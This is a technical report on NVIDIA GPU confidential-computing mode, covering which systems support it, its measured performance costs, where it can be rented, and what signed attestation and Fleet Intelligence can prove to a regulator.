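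### Two different defaults

NVIDIA ships its data-center GPUs with the mode off, and they stay that way until an administrator goes through something like Hailu's procedure.

NVIDIA's software for confidential containers has the opposite default. It runs on Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing programs across many servers. NVIDIA's *Managing the Confidential Computing Mode* gives "on" as the default for the whole cluster, so the software turns the mode on for the GPUs it manages unless someone changes the setting. But an operator who installs and configures this software has already decided to use confidential computing, so its default is weak evidence of how most GPUs run.

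The cluster's administrator can still change the mode after installation. A label on an individual server can set the mode to on, off or Protected PCIe, overriding the cluster's default. When the label changes, the software changes the mode and resets the GPU, but it doesn't clear users' jobs off the server first, so the administrator has to. Two other labels show which mode the software last applied and whether the server is ready for confidential work. These labels are the cluster's own records and the GPU doesn't sign them, so a regulator who distrusts the operator would still need attestation.

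### Support by generation

The table shows the largest group of GPUs that one protected workload can use on each kind of system. HGX is NVIDIA's standard board for servers with up to eight linked GPUs.

| System | Largest protected group | Traffic between GPUs | Standing in NVIDIA's documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper H100 and H200 | One GPU per CVM | None | Listed |
| Hopper HGX H100 and H200 in Protected PCIe mode | Eight GPUs in one CVM | Not encrypted | Listed, for air-cooled servers only |
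| Hopper H800 and H20 (export variants) | One GPU per CVM | None | Minimum firmware listed; no clear listing for eight GPUs |
| Blackwell HGX B200 and B300 | Up to eight GPUs | Encrypted | Listed |
| Blackwell RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition | One GPU per CVM | None | Listed |
| Grace Blackwell GB200 and GB300 | None confirmed | Unconfirmed | No listed configuration |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs | Encrypted | Advertised, but not on the list for confidential containers |

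On Hopper, ordinary confidential-computing mode works with one GPU per confidential virtual machine (CVM). A server can run several such CVMs side by side, but their GPUs can't work together on one job, so the mode can't run a model too large for a single GPU.

For Hopper, NVIDIA offers a mode called Protected PCIe, in which the administrator assigns all eight GPUs, and the four switches that connect them, to a single confidential virtual machine. Data moving between the CPU and the GPUs is still encrypted. To improve performance, NVIDIA removed encryption for data moving between the GPUs over NVLink, its fast direct connection. The switches therefore handle readable data, so attestation in this mode covers them as well as the GPUs, and no other virtual machine can share them.

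NVIDIA supports Protected PCIe only on air-cooled servers with all eight GPUs in use. The software can't replace its encryption keys during a session, so an operator who wants new keys has to shut down the CVM and start another. If a long job uses up the counter values that keep each encrypted message unique, data transfers fail and the application crashes.

Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic, so a verifier no longer has to trust the switches that carry it. Support for this arrived in stages. In August 2025, NVIDIA still allowed only one B200 per CVM, a limit it called temporary. By March 2026, the cloud company Corvex (2026) had announced a production deployment of Intel-based HGX B200 servers with encrypted links between GPUs. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for confidential containers later added the B300, for single-GPU and multi-GPU use.

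Whether a server can have confidential-computing mode on for some GPUs and off for others depends on the software. With ordinary virtual machines, an administrator can leave some GPUs unprotected. NVIDIA's confidential containers require every GPU on the host to be in the mode and to belong to the same virtual machine. This stricter arrangement is more convenient for a regulator because it leaves no GPU in the server free for other work.

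Vera Rubin extends the protected area to a whole rack. NVIDIA describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as a single security domain of 72 GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs, and VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection among them. NVIDIA's support list for confidential containers has no entry for Vera Rubin, so it is less clear than for an HGX server which firmware and software an operator would need.

### GB200 and GB300

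It is unclear whether Grace-based systems support the mode. The mode needs a CPU that can run a CVM. NVIDIA's lists of suitable processors for Protected PCIe and confidential containers include two AMD generations (Milan and Genoa) and two Intel ones (Emerald Rapids and Granite Rapids), but not Grace.

Some evidence suggests that larger Grace Blackwell systems do support the mode. In *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, another NVIDIA forum thread, a user learned that the DGX Spark, a small computer with a Grace Blackwell chip, can't run it. The user then asked whether this applied to all Grace Blackwell chips, including the GB200. The person who replied said the limit is specific to the small chip, which implies that the GB200 has some support, but didn't say what an operator would have to install. On its marketing page *Secure AI*, the server maker Supermicro offers the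 GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 Grace CPUs, with NVIDIA confidential computing.

VentureBeat, however, calls the Vera Rubin NVL72 the first rack-scale platform with confidential computing across its CPUs, GPUs and NVLink, which suggests that the GB300 rack doesn't cover all three. The GB300's GPUs may support confidential computing while the system lacks complete CPU support for it. Until NVIDIA publishes a working configuration, a regulator shouldn't assume that an operator could protect and attest a whole workload on these machines. The gap matters because Supermicro sells the GB300 rack for models with more than a trillion parameters, and rules about very large models would target such systems.

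### Bare metal, partitioned GPUs and clusters

Many AI companies run their software directly on a server, without a virtual machine, an arrangement called bare metal. NVIDIA now advertises "Confidential Bare-Metal" for AI companies with dedicated servers, but its description doesn't list the GPUs and CPUs that support it. NVIDIA's documented procedures for Hopper and HGX Blackwell all use virtual machines or containers. Bare metal also requires a verifier to trust the AI company's own administrators.

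Operators can also divide one GPU among several users. NVIDIA's support lists cover only whole GPUs assigned to a virtual machine, not Multi-Instance GPU, which splits a chip into separate hardware partitions. The August 2025 release also does not support the Multi-Process Service, which lets several programs share a GPU, although NVIDIA says a later release might. A cloud provider that rents out fractions of a GPU would probably have to stop doing so on machines in confidential-computing mode.

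The lack of support for clusters is the most serious gap for governance, because companies train their largest models on thousands of GPUs in many servers. These clusters normally use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card move data directly into and out of GPU memory. Confidential-computing mode exists partly to keep outside devices away from that memory, and NVIDIA lists GPUDirect RDMA as incompatible with the mode, not as a feature it might add later.

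An operator could still turn the mode on in every server of a cluster. Each server could run its own CVM and pass its own attestation, and the CVMs could exchange encrypted data over the network through their CPUs. This route would be slower, though, and NVIDIA's lists contain no configuration in which one protected workload covers several HGX servers. The Vera Rubin rack raises the limit from eight GPUs to 72, still far fewer than a large training cluster has.

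### H800 and H20

NVIDIA made the H800 and H20 for the Chinese market, with reduced performance to fit US export limits. Both can run the mode on a single GPU. NVIDIA's release notes list a minimum firmware version for each, and the forum thread on the H800 confirms that its owners can use the same administration tool and guides as H100 owners.

Judging by the version numbers, the H800's minimum firmware appears considerably older than the version required for the H100 and H200, and the H20's falls in between. Some H800s may therefore need no firmware update. Support for Protected PCIe is less certain, because NVIDIA's announcement of that mode names only the H100 and H200. An operator with eight H800s in a server could protect each GPU separately but might not be able to protect a job that uses all eight.

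### What an update could reach

Operators could turn the mode on in HGX B200 and B300 servers and in air-cooled H100 and H200 servers by changing the configuration and, where necessary, updating the firmware, provided that the servers' CPUs can run a confidential virtual machine (CVM). The mode could then protect a job running on all eight GPUs. On liquid-cooled Hopper servers and, as far as NVIDIA's documents show, on the H800 and H20, the same changes would protect only jobs that fit on one GPU.

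Whether a server can run the mode also depends on its CPU. An H100 server with a fourth-generation Intel Xeon has a suitable GPU, but NVIDIA's lists start with the fifth generation, so its owner might have to replace the CPUs or the whole server. The lists are incomplete, though. Hailu describes a working setup on fifth-generation AMD processors, which are also missing from them. A government would need an inventory of CPUs as well as GPUs to know how much of a country's Hopper fleet could run the mode.

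No update would make the mode available on GPUs older than Hopper or on the DGX Spark. The GB200 and GB300 could use it only if their hardware allows it and NVIDIA publishes a working configuration. Operators of large training clusters could turn the mode on in each HGX server, but the clusters would lose the direct network transfers they normally depend on. A rule requiring the mode on deployed chips could therefore cover work that fits in one server, such as answering users' requests with a trained model, well before it could cover the training of the largest models.

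## What does running in the mode cost, and how widely is it used?

Confidential-computing mode typically reduces a server's output by a few percent when a company answers users' requests with software adapted to the mode. With unadapted software, the loss can exceed a third. Training throughput on eight GPUs falls by roughly 10% to 32%, and nobody appears to have published measurements for training across several servers. There seems to be no public count of GPUs running in the mode, so the common belief that operators rarely enable it rests on indirect evidence.

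### Where the slowdown comes from

The mode barely slows arithmetic inside the GPU. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) ran a chain of 96,000 matrix multiplications, the main operation in an AI model, on an NVIDIA B300. It took 7.03 seconds with the mode off and 7.04 seconds with it on. Data in GPU memory stays unencrypted, so the mode adds little work to a program that runs entirely inside the GPU. It causes delays when data or commands enter or leave the GPU.

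One delay comes from the encrypted staging buffer between CPU and GPU. Yin and Wang found that, for a single program, the buffer cut the transfer rate from 55.5 to 11.3 gigabytes per second on the B300, and from 55.3 to 10.0 on the older H200. Both chips slowed to about the same rate, so the limit is probably the staging method. Running several programs at once recovered part of the lost speed.

Confidential-computing mode also slows the commands the CPU sends to tell the GPU what to compute, because each one goes through an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that one command on a B200 took 3.45 microseconds with the mode off and 15.7 with it on. These delays add up because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In a test with vLLM, a popular program for serving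 models, each round of tokens took about 185 commands, so the mode added about 2.3 milliseconds to a round that otherwise took 4.5. The server's output fell by a third, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second.

Programmers can avoid much of this by recording a sequence of commands once, as a "CUDA graph", and replaying it with a single command. In an artificial test with about 181 commands per round, Asad and Grunseid found that the mode made each round 2.41 times as long without a graph and 1.04 times as long with one. vLLM already used graphs in the test above, but split them into many pieces.

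The mode can also leave the GPU idle. After each round, the GPU sends the new tokens back to the CPU, and serving software normally prepares the next round during that copy. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, explain that the mode can make the CPU wait for the copy to finish before preparing the next round. In Asad and Grunseid's test of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the GPU was busy 74% of the time with the mode off and 57% with it on, and output fell by 39%. Moving the wait to a separate thread can return the time per token to normal.

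When a job runs on several GPUs, the mode also slows communication between them. Asad and Grunseid found that Blackwell's encrypted NVLink lost 10% to 18% of its bandwidth, and the delay for a short message rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. Encryption may not be the main reason for the delay, since Verma and Drean measured an extra 9 to 13 microseconds per exchange on H200s, which don't encrypt NVLink, and 10 to 15 on B300s. They suspect a set-up step in NVIDIA's firmware, but they couldn't inspect the firmware to check.

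In confidential-computing mode, Blackwell also loses the ability to add up partial results in the switches that connect its GPUs. Data passes through the switches in a form they can't read, so the GPUs have to do the adding themselves.

Disabling the profiling tools can also cause a slowdown. The mode restricts performance counters and precise timers, and some AI software times different versions of a routine to choose which one to use. Asad and Grunseid report that these timings can be negative in the mode, so the software may choose a slow version. NVIDIA has fixed this in one library, FlashInfer, by reading a different clock on the GPU.

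### Inference

Most of these overheads are fixed amounts per command, copy or exchange, so they matter least when the GPU does a lot of arithmetic in between. A long inference job on one GPU is close to ideal because the model's weights cross from the CPU once and then stay in GPU memory, and there are no other GPUs to exchange data with. Serving many requests together also helps, since each command then does more work. On an H200, Schambach and colleagues found that the penalty shrank as they increased the number of requests and the length of the inputs.

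Asad and Grunseid provide the most detailed figures for Blackwell. They ran each workload twice on a server with two Intel Xeon 6767P processors and eight B200s, using the same GPUs and disks both times. The mode was on in a confidential virtual machine (CVM) for one run and off in an ordinary virtual machine for the other, so the comparison includes the overhead of protecting the CPU's memory. The models ranged from small ones to Qwen3.5-397B, which has 397 billion parameters, and most tests used SGLang, another program for serving models.

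| Inference on B200s | Output lost |
|---|---|
| One GPU, Qwen3-8B, standard SGLang | 34–39% |
| One GPU, Nemotron-3-Super-120B, standard SGLang | 2–3% |
| One GPU, Qwen2.5-72B, adapted SGLang | Usually about 1% or less; 6.5% at worst |
| Four GPUs, MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), long answers | 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, MiniMax-M2.7, long answers | 2.8–3.6% |
| Eight GPUs, MiniMax-M2.7, short answers | 14% |

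The large gap between Qwen3-8B and Nemotron comes from software. In Nemotron's design, each round already waits for the previous one, so the mode had no overlap to remove. MiniMax-M2.7's overhead varied with answer length because the GPUs exchange a lot of data while processing the prompt, and a 2,048-token answer spreads that overhead over more work than a 256-token one.

Yin and Wang tested workloads that move data more often. On B300s, a lightly loaded server running GPT-OSS-120B lost only 1.1% of its output because it had idle time. Fully loaded servers lost 13% to 14% with two conventional models and 25% to 28% with two mixture-of-experts models, which make more small transfers because they send each token through only some of their parts. In the worst case, a server that kept fetching saved conversations from CPU memory, the average wait for the first token rose from 405 to 935 milliseconds.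 Most of these figures come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little.

Changing one setting recovered much of the loss. vLLM normally prepares the next round while the current one finishes, but on the B300 this slowed the server when the mode was on. Disabling the feature raised output from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, compared with 4,522 with the mode off. Yin and Wang also wrote a loader for the mode that cut the time to load GPT-OSS-120B from 287 seconds to 8.4.

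NVIDIA advertises that GPUs in confidential-computing mode can deliver up to 98% of normal inference performance. In its test of Qwen3.5-397B on a B300 server, the mode reduced performance by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the number of requests and prompt length. The server without the mode ran without an SGLang option that can speed up exchanges between GPUs, so the loss might have been larger compared with a fully tuned server.

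Verma and Drean found much larger slowdowns with vLLM. When they ran Kimi K2.6 across eight B300s for a single user, the mode more than doubled the time between tokens. With 32 users and long prompts, the increase was 49%. But with software that NVIDIA had adapted to the mode, they measured increases as low as about 1% for some workloads.

All these Blackwell figures come from companies with a commercial interest in confidential computing. Verma and Drean work for Tinfoil, which offers private AI services, and the other independent tests come from Phala and Confidential.ai, which also work on confidential computing. These companies have a reason to prefer low figures, so the high ones from Tinfoil and Phala are more credible. The low figures are probably achievable too, but only after some engineering. A regulator that ordered operators to turn the mode on tomorrow should expect many to see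 losses closer to 30% than 3% at first.

Faster chips won't necessarily reduce the performance loss. With the same software and workload, Yin and Wang measured a loss of about 10% on the RTX PRO 6000 and 26% on the much faster B300, because arithmetic had sped up while the staging path had not. Verma and Drean expect a new method of encrypting traffic at the device to remove the staging path, but support for it in Linux and other software is still incomplete.

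Earlier results for Hopper look better, partly because researchers mostly tested one GPU. According to Yin and Wang, those studies found that computation inside the GPU ran within a few percent of normal speed. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) describes two of the studies, in which Zhu and colleagues identified transfers between CPU and GPU as an important source of delay, and Martínez Ibarra and colleagues found that swapping models took longer in the mode. Later work has confirmed both findings, but the earlier figures shouldn't be used as estimates for an eight-GPU Blackwell server.

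### Training

Two groups have measured training on eight GPUs in confidential-computing mode. Asad and Grunseid trained two of their own models on B200s with Megatron, NVIDIA's software for large training runs. Verma and Drean fine-tuned existing models, Gemma 4 31B on H200s and Llama 3.3 70B on B300s, using a different NVIDIA package. They ran each test once per setting and took the median speed, typically over 80 to 100 steps after a warm-up.

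| Study | GPUs | Training job | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit numbers | 12% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | Same model, 8-bit numbers | 19% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | 43-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model | 10% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200 | Gemma 4 31B, all weights | 18% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200 | Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 32% |
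| Verma and Drean | 8 B300 | Llama 3.3 70B, all weights | 21% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300 | Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 30% |

Asad and Grunseid's headline figure of 10% to 13% is the increase in time per step, which is slightly larger than the share of output lost. The figure excludes their 8-bit result. The 8-bit method was slower than the 16-bit one in that test even with the mode off, so an operator would have had little reason to use it.

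LoRA fine-tunes a model by updating a small set of added weights. This reduces the arithmetic in each step but needs much of the same coordination, so the mode's fixed delays take up a larger share of the time. A similar effect might explain why Asad and Grunseid's performance losses are lower. Their 41-billion-parameter model took about 14 seconds per step, so a fixed delay would be a small share of that time. But the two groups used different models, software and GPUs, so nobody can say how much each difference contributed.

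They also disagree about the cause. Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole loss to encrypted traffic between GPUs, but that can't explain the 18% loss on H200s, whose NVLink traffic isn't encrypted. Verma and Drean's explanation, which also includes slower commands and firmware delays, fits both sets of results better.

Some older figures are far worse, but they call for caution. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported that training on four protected GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average as without protection, and 41.6 times as long for one version of GPT-2. NVIDIA hadn't yet released drivers for protected training on several GPUs, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own encryption code and ran it on the GPUs. They checked it against an H100 in the mode, but only for one GPU. Sending data in larger batches cut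 the GPT-2 slowdown to about 3 times. In the newer tests, training with Blackwell's built-in link encryption took at most about 1.4 times as long.

Neither recent study covers training across several servers. Asad and Grunseid explain that because direct network transfers are blocked, data moving between servers has to use the same encrypted CPU path, which carries only about 10 gigabytes per second. They didn't measure the effect on training, but it could easily be larger than any of the losses in the table.

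### Operating costs

The mode supports less hardware and software, and it also takes away some of operators' flexibility in assigning GPUs. On a B300 server, Yin and Wang could assign GPUs to a customer only in fixed groups of one, two, four or eight, so a customer who needed three would have to take four. Activating or releasing a group took 10 to 20 seconds, and a bug in the host's management software kept them from fully testing the eight-GPU group.

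Engineers also have less information when something goes wrong. NVIDIA's profiler still runs in the mode but turns off its GPU tracing. Asad and Grunseid had to enable a debug mode to time individual commands, and this added its own delays. One of their early tests also showed a 16% loss on a workload that really lost 2%, because earlier programs had left the GPU in a bad state. After that they restarted the machine before every measurement.

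Each firmware or driver update creates more work because the verifier has to approve the new version. If the verifier also checks the customer's program, every new build of that program needs approval too. CENSUS, a security consultancy, argues that attestation needs continuing engineering to stay reliable across updates and different systems. Operators would also be wise to repeat their speed tests, because one change to the serving software can change a server's output by 30%.

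The mode uses little memory, reserving about 700 megabytes on a B200, which has roughly 183 gigabytes available. Asad and Grunseid also report that it doesn't raise power consumption, and that a GPU draws less power when the mode slows it down. But in their worst test with Qwen3-8B, output fell by 39% while power fell by only 21%, so each token took about 29% more GPU electricity.

### What a 1,000-GPU cluster would lose in a year

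Suppose a company has 1,000 GPUs in 125 servers, and each server trains its own model all year. The cluster provides 8.76 million GPU-hours (1,000 × 8,760). In Asad and Grunseid's 16-bit training test, a step took 13.95 seconds with the mode off and 15.8 seconds with it on. At that rate, the cluster would lose 11.7% of its output (1 − 13.95/15.8).

The company would lose about 1.03 million GPU-hours, the output of 117 GPUs over a year. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $3.1 million. To replace the lost output, the company would have to buy 133 more GPUs rather than 117, because the new ones would also run in the mode.

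The same calculation for other workloads gives very different results.

| Workload on all 125 servers | Output lost | GPU-hours lost per year | Extra GPUs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted inference, long answers | 3% | 0.26 million | 31 |
| 16-bit training | 11.7% | 1.03 million | 133 |
| Fine-tuning all weights on B300s | 21% | 1.84 million | 266 |
| LoRA fine-tuning on H200s | 32.3% | 2.83 million | 477 |
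| Unadapted inference, worst Qwen3-8B case | 38.9% | 3.41 million | 637 |

These figures assume the GPUs are never idle. If they were busy 70% of the time, the loss from 16-bit training would fall to about 720,000 GPU-hours, and the company might make up some of it by using idle time. If all 1,000 GPUs worked on one model, the loss would probably be larger, but there is no measurement to base an estimate on.

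An audit that repeats a sample of the work on a few protected machines would avoid the slowdown elsewhere, but it would tie up those machines. Setting aside 10 of the 125 servers would take about 700,000 GPU-hours a year. That is slightly less than the GPU-hours lost by running all the training in the mode, and more than those lost by running well-adapted inference in it.

### Where customers can rent protected GPUs

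NVIDIA's software for the mode is fairly new. It entered private preview in July 2023. NVIDIA announced general support for single H100s in April 2024, according to *Confidential Compute*, an index of the company's posts. Support for eight-GPU Hopper servers followed in April 2025.

Microsoft Azure was the first cloud to offer H100s in the mode, according to Su's *Now in General Availability*. The service was open to all customers by October 2024 (Jehudi, 2024, *Ubuntu powers Azure’s confidential AI offering*). Google's H100 service is also generally available (Google Cloud, *From clicks to clusters*) and uses a machine type with one GPU.

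Google has since added Blackwell GPUs. dpa-AFX's *Google Cloud, NVIDIA To Make Vera Rubin-Powered A5X Instances Generally Available* (2026) reports that the mode is generally available on Google's G4 virtual machines and Google plans to offer it on whole racks without virtual machines. ServerNews' *Google Cloud и NVIDIA запустят в ноябре инстансы на базе Vera Rubin* lists the GB300 NVL72 among the systems that would get the rack-scale version. This is stronger evidence that the GB300 will support confidential computing than anything in NVIDIA's support lists, but Google hasn't launched the rack-scale service yet.

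Smaller companies offer the mode as well. BriefGlance's *Corvex Achieves Confidential Computing Milestone on NVIDIA HGX B200 Systems* (2026) dates Corvex's production deployment to 3 March 2026. Tinfoil rents out access to AI models and runs them all in protected hardware.

| Provider | GPU | Service | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | H100 NVL | NCC H100 v5 virtual machines | General |
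| Google Cloud | One H100 | Confidential virtual machines and Kubernetes nodes on A3 | General |
| Google Cloud | RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | Confidential G4 virtual machines | General |
| Google Cloud | GB300 NVL72 | Rack-scale protection on A4X Max bare metal | Planned |
| Corvex | HGX B200 | Servers with encrypted links between GPUs | In production |
| Tinfoil | Tested on H200 and B300 | Hosted AI models | In service |

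Other providers may have similar services, but when Lee and colleagues reviewed the market in early 2025, they mentioned protected GPUs only at Azure. Amazon offered confidential virtual machines with CPU protection at the time.

Several companies have products that use these machines. Duality Technologies lets customers train and run language models on Google's confidential H100s, according to *Duality & Google Cloud launch confidential AI with GPU power* (Knowles, 2025). ServerNews lists Vertebrae, Polaris Cloud and Confidential Core AI as customers of the confidential G4 machines, for uses that include private conversations and AI agents whose work customers can verify.

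Verma and Drean say Tinfoil measured the mode's overhead on multi-GPU Hopper servers, working with Meta on Llama inference and with Workshop Labs on further training of Kimi K2-Thinking. These tests don't show that either company uses the mode for its regular work.

### How many GPUs run in the mode?

NVIDIA could probably estimate how widely the mode is used, because verifiers fetch reference measurements and certificate status from the company, but no such estimate appears to be public. The number of GPUs enrolled in Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA's monitoring service, wouldn't measure that, since operators can enrol GPUs with the mode off.

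Surveys show more about interest in confidential computing than about its use. In a study by the market-research firm IDC (2025), 75% of 600 IT leaders said their organizations already used it, but only 18% had it in production and 57% were running pilots. The study covered every form of confidential computing, including CPU-only, and it counted organizations, so a bank with one protected database would count the same as a cloud with 10,000 protected GPUs.

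A summary of the study from a Linux Foundation project reports higher production rates in some industries, including 37% in financial services and 29% in healthcare. It also says 84% of respondents found checking attestation challenging and 75% cited a skills shortage. These answers suggest why pilots might not turn into regular use, though again they aren't specific to GPUs.

ABI Research's *Confidential Computing Expands from CPUs to GPUs, Containers, and Agentic AI* calls GPUs a major catalyst for adoption. This describes the market's direction but not how many GPUs run in the mode today.

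The claim that operators rarely enable the mode is an inference from three facts: GPUs ship with it off, turning it on requires particular hardware and software, and the clouds known to offer it do so on only a few kinds of machine. The claim is best supported for large training clusters, because the mode blocks the network transfers they depend on. The support is weaker for running trained models, where a company that sells privacy has a good reason to accept a performance loss of a few percent.

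Use could also grow quickly among the companies that regulators care about most. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) dates the launch of NVIDIA's Confidential Bare Metal to 21 October 2026 and says it is meant for developers of frontier models, including those who rent from neoclouds (providers that specialize in AI computing). These developers have valuable weights to protect from the data center's owner, so they might turn the mode on without any government asking.

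## What can a GPU prove about itself when the mode is off?

With confidential-computing mode off, a Blackwell GPU can still prove that it is genuine and show which chip it is and which firmware it runs. NVIDIA's general-purpose tools don't offer this for Hopper, so an H100 or H200 has to enter the mode, at least briefly, to produce a signed report by a method NVIDIA supports. Hopper chips already have the signing key and measured boot that such a report needs, so the limit is probably in their firmware or in what NVIDIA has chosen to support, but NVIDIA hasn't given a reason.

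### Getting a signed report from a Blackwell GPU

NVIDIA originally built its attestation software for confidential computing. Version 1.0.0 of its Attestation SDK, which collects and checks GPU evidence, had to run inside a confidential virtual machine (CVM). For a later version, NVIDIA also lists "general GPU attestation (non-CC)" as a use, which doesn't need a CVM.

That second use relies mainly on Corelib, a library that collects evidence from a GPU with the mode off. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to Corelib, it communicates directly with the GPU's firmware through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard way for a device to present its certificates and signed measurements. Blackwell is the only architecture on Corelib's compatibility list.

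An operator collects the evidence with one command in NVIDIA's `nvattest` tool. NVIDIA's *Getting Started* explains its parts.

| Part of the command | Purpose |
|---|---|
| `sudo` | Runs the tool as root, the account with full control of the machine |
| `nvattest collect-evidence` | Gets evidence from the GPU without checking it |
| `--gpu-evidence-source=corelib` | Uses Corelib in place of NVML, the management library that the tool uses by default |
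| `--gpu-architecture=blackwell` | Names the GPU generation, which Corelib requires |
| `--nonce` | Supplies the verifier's nonce, written as 64 hexadecimal characters (256 bits) |
| `--format=json` | Produces output that other programs can read easily |

Because the command needs root access, a regulator can't collect evidence over the network without help from the operator or from software the operator has installed. The operator can refuse to run the command or run it on only some GPUs, but root access shouldn't let the operator forge a report.

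The regulator should choose the nonce to rule out an old report. NVIDIA recommends always providing a nonce in production, but the command works without one.

For each GPU, the tool returns the architecture, the nonce, the attestation report and the certificate chain. It also returns a result code and a message for the whole request. A code of zero means only that the collection worked, because no verifier has checked the evidence yet.

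The GPU signs only one of these fields, the attestation report. The certificates have their own signatures, and the tool on the host fills in the rest. A regulator should therefore look for its nonce inside the signed report, because an operator could type any value into the separate nonce field.

The regulator can then send the evidence to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service. According to NVIDIA's *Attest GPU V2*, a request contains a nonce, the GPU architecture and a list of reports with their certificates, so one request can cover several GPUs. The service checks the evidence much as it does for a GPU with the mode on.

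The regulator could also run the check on its own computer. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to `nvattest`, the tool accepts evidence saved in a file and includes a local verifier. The operator would only need to run the collection command and send back the file.

Corelib may also work on NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 systems, where support for the mode is unclear because NVIDIA lists no configuration for running it. Corelib runs on Arm processors, the type these systems use, but the compatibility list names only the Blackwell architecture and no particular systems, so an operator would have to test whether it works on them. If it does, a regulator could identify the chips in a GB200 rack even without any way to attest their workloads.

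### How Fleet Intelligence works

Collecting evidence by hand from thousands of GPUs would be impractical. Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service that NVIDIA (2026) made generally available in May, automates this. The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. NVIDIA publishes the agent's source code so that customers can see what it collects.

1. The operator installs the agent and enrols it with a token from NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *Usage* explains that the agent then stores the addresses of NVIDIA's servers, including one that supplies nonces.
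2. The agent reads the GPUs' power use, temperature and errors, along with information about the host, and sends these to NVIDIA. By default it does this every minute and updates the inventory every hour.
3. Once a day, or when the operator asks, the agent uses the Attestation SDK and Corelib to collect signed evidence from the server's GPUs.
4. The agent sends the evidence to NVIDIA's attestation service, which returns a pass or a fail.
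5. The operator sees the result on a dashboard and can download it in a report.

This is much less burdensome for an operator than running in confidential-computing mode. NVIDIA expects the agent to use under 1% of the CPU and less than 500 megabytes of memory, and the operator doesn't have to move any work into a confidential virtual machine (CVM).

The operator controls whether and how often attestation runs. NVIDIA's *Configuration* gives a default interval of 24 hours and a minimum of five minutes, and describes a setting that disables attestation. An operator can also stop the agent or unenrol it with a single command. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*, NVIDIA stresses that the software only observes. The agent can't shut down a GPU or limit what the GPU does.

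However, a missed check shows up in the inventory, which records when each server last had an integrity check and when someone removed a server from the service. A regulator could require daily checks and investigate any gap, though network failures and repairs would also cause gaps. NVIDIA now requires neoclouds outside the United States to use the service, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, but many other operators can still choose whether to use it.

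According to NVIDIA's *RPM Installation*, the agent can attest only Blackwell and newer GPUs, and only on systems with the mode *off*. When the mode is on, software inside the CVM has to request the GPU's report instead. In a cloud, the customer controls that software, so turning the mode on might make it harder for the provider to supply device evidence, because it would need the customer's help.

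### What the GPU signs and what the host reports

Fleet Intelligence shows signed and unsigned information side by side. The table separates them, using mainly the fields in NVIDIA's *Get inventory report*.

| Information | Where it comes from | Does the GPU's signature support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Device identifier and hardware model | The GPU's report and certificates | Yes |
| VBIOS version and firmware measurements | The GPU's report | Yes |
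| Driver, operating-system and agent versions | Software on the host | No |
| Serial numbers and number of GPUs | Software on the host | No |
| Power, temperature and utilization | Readings that the agent collects on the host | No |
| Compute zone | A label the operator gives the agent | No |
| City, country and coordinates | An estimate, by a method the field list doesn't describe | No |

Any "yes" applies only to GPUs the service can attest. The inventory has six possible results for an integrity check, including "Unsupported", which is presumably the result for a Hopper server.

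The signed information omits the driver version. When confidential-computing mode is on, NVIDIA's verified claims include the driver version and whether secure boot and debugging are on. The attestation results in the Fleet Intelligence inventory include the VBIOS version but have no field for any of those three, though the underlying report might still contain some of them. A regulator with only the inventory would have to take the operator's word for which driver a server was using.

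Unsigned information can also be wrong by accident. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes list a bug that gave GB200 GPUs duplicate serial numbers, which could confuse a government trying to count chips. A chip registry should use the device identifier from the signed report, because two genuine GPUs can't share one.

Publishing the agent's source code doesn't solve this problem. It lets customers confirm that the official agent collects only what NVIDIA claims, but an operator could also modify the code and run a dishonest version. A regulator couldn't tell, because the GPU's report doesn't include a measurement of the agent. A modified agent could invent serial numbers, temperatures and driver versions, though it couldn't make a Blackwell GPU sign false firmware measurements.

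NVIDIA can also sign a whole inventory report, and NVIDIA's *Reports* recommends this for regulatory compliance and audits. Anyone with NVIDIA's public key and a free tool can confirm that Fleet Intelligence produced the file and that nobody has changed it since. An operator therefore can't delete an unfavorable row without detection before giving the file to a regulator. But if the agent had already sent a false serial number, NVIDIA would sign that too. For a Hopper server, this is the only signature available, because the GPU itself has signed nothing.

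### Location from network delay

In December 2025, Reuters reported that NVIDIA had built software that could estimate where its GPUs were. The software times messages between a customer's machines and NVIDIA's servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*. The estimate would be about as precise as ordinary internet geolocation, which might identify a country but not a building.

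NVIDIA's installation guide limits the agent's attestation to systems with confidential-computing mode off. So when the Turkish broadcaster TRT World reported that the feature relies on the GPUs' confidential-computing functions, "functions" probably referred to the signing key and attestation software that the two products share, rather than the mode itself.

Fleet Intelligence now records a city, country and coordinates for each server, but NVIDIA's field list doesn't explain how the service obtains them. The service might use network delay, the server's public internet address or both. An internet address alone is weak evidence because an operator can route traffic through a computer in another country, and the agent has a proxy setting that could allow this.

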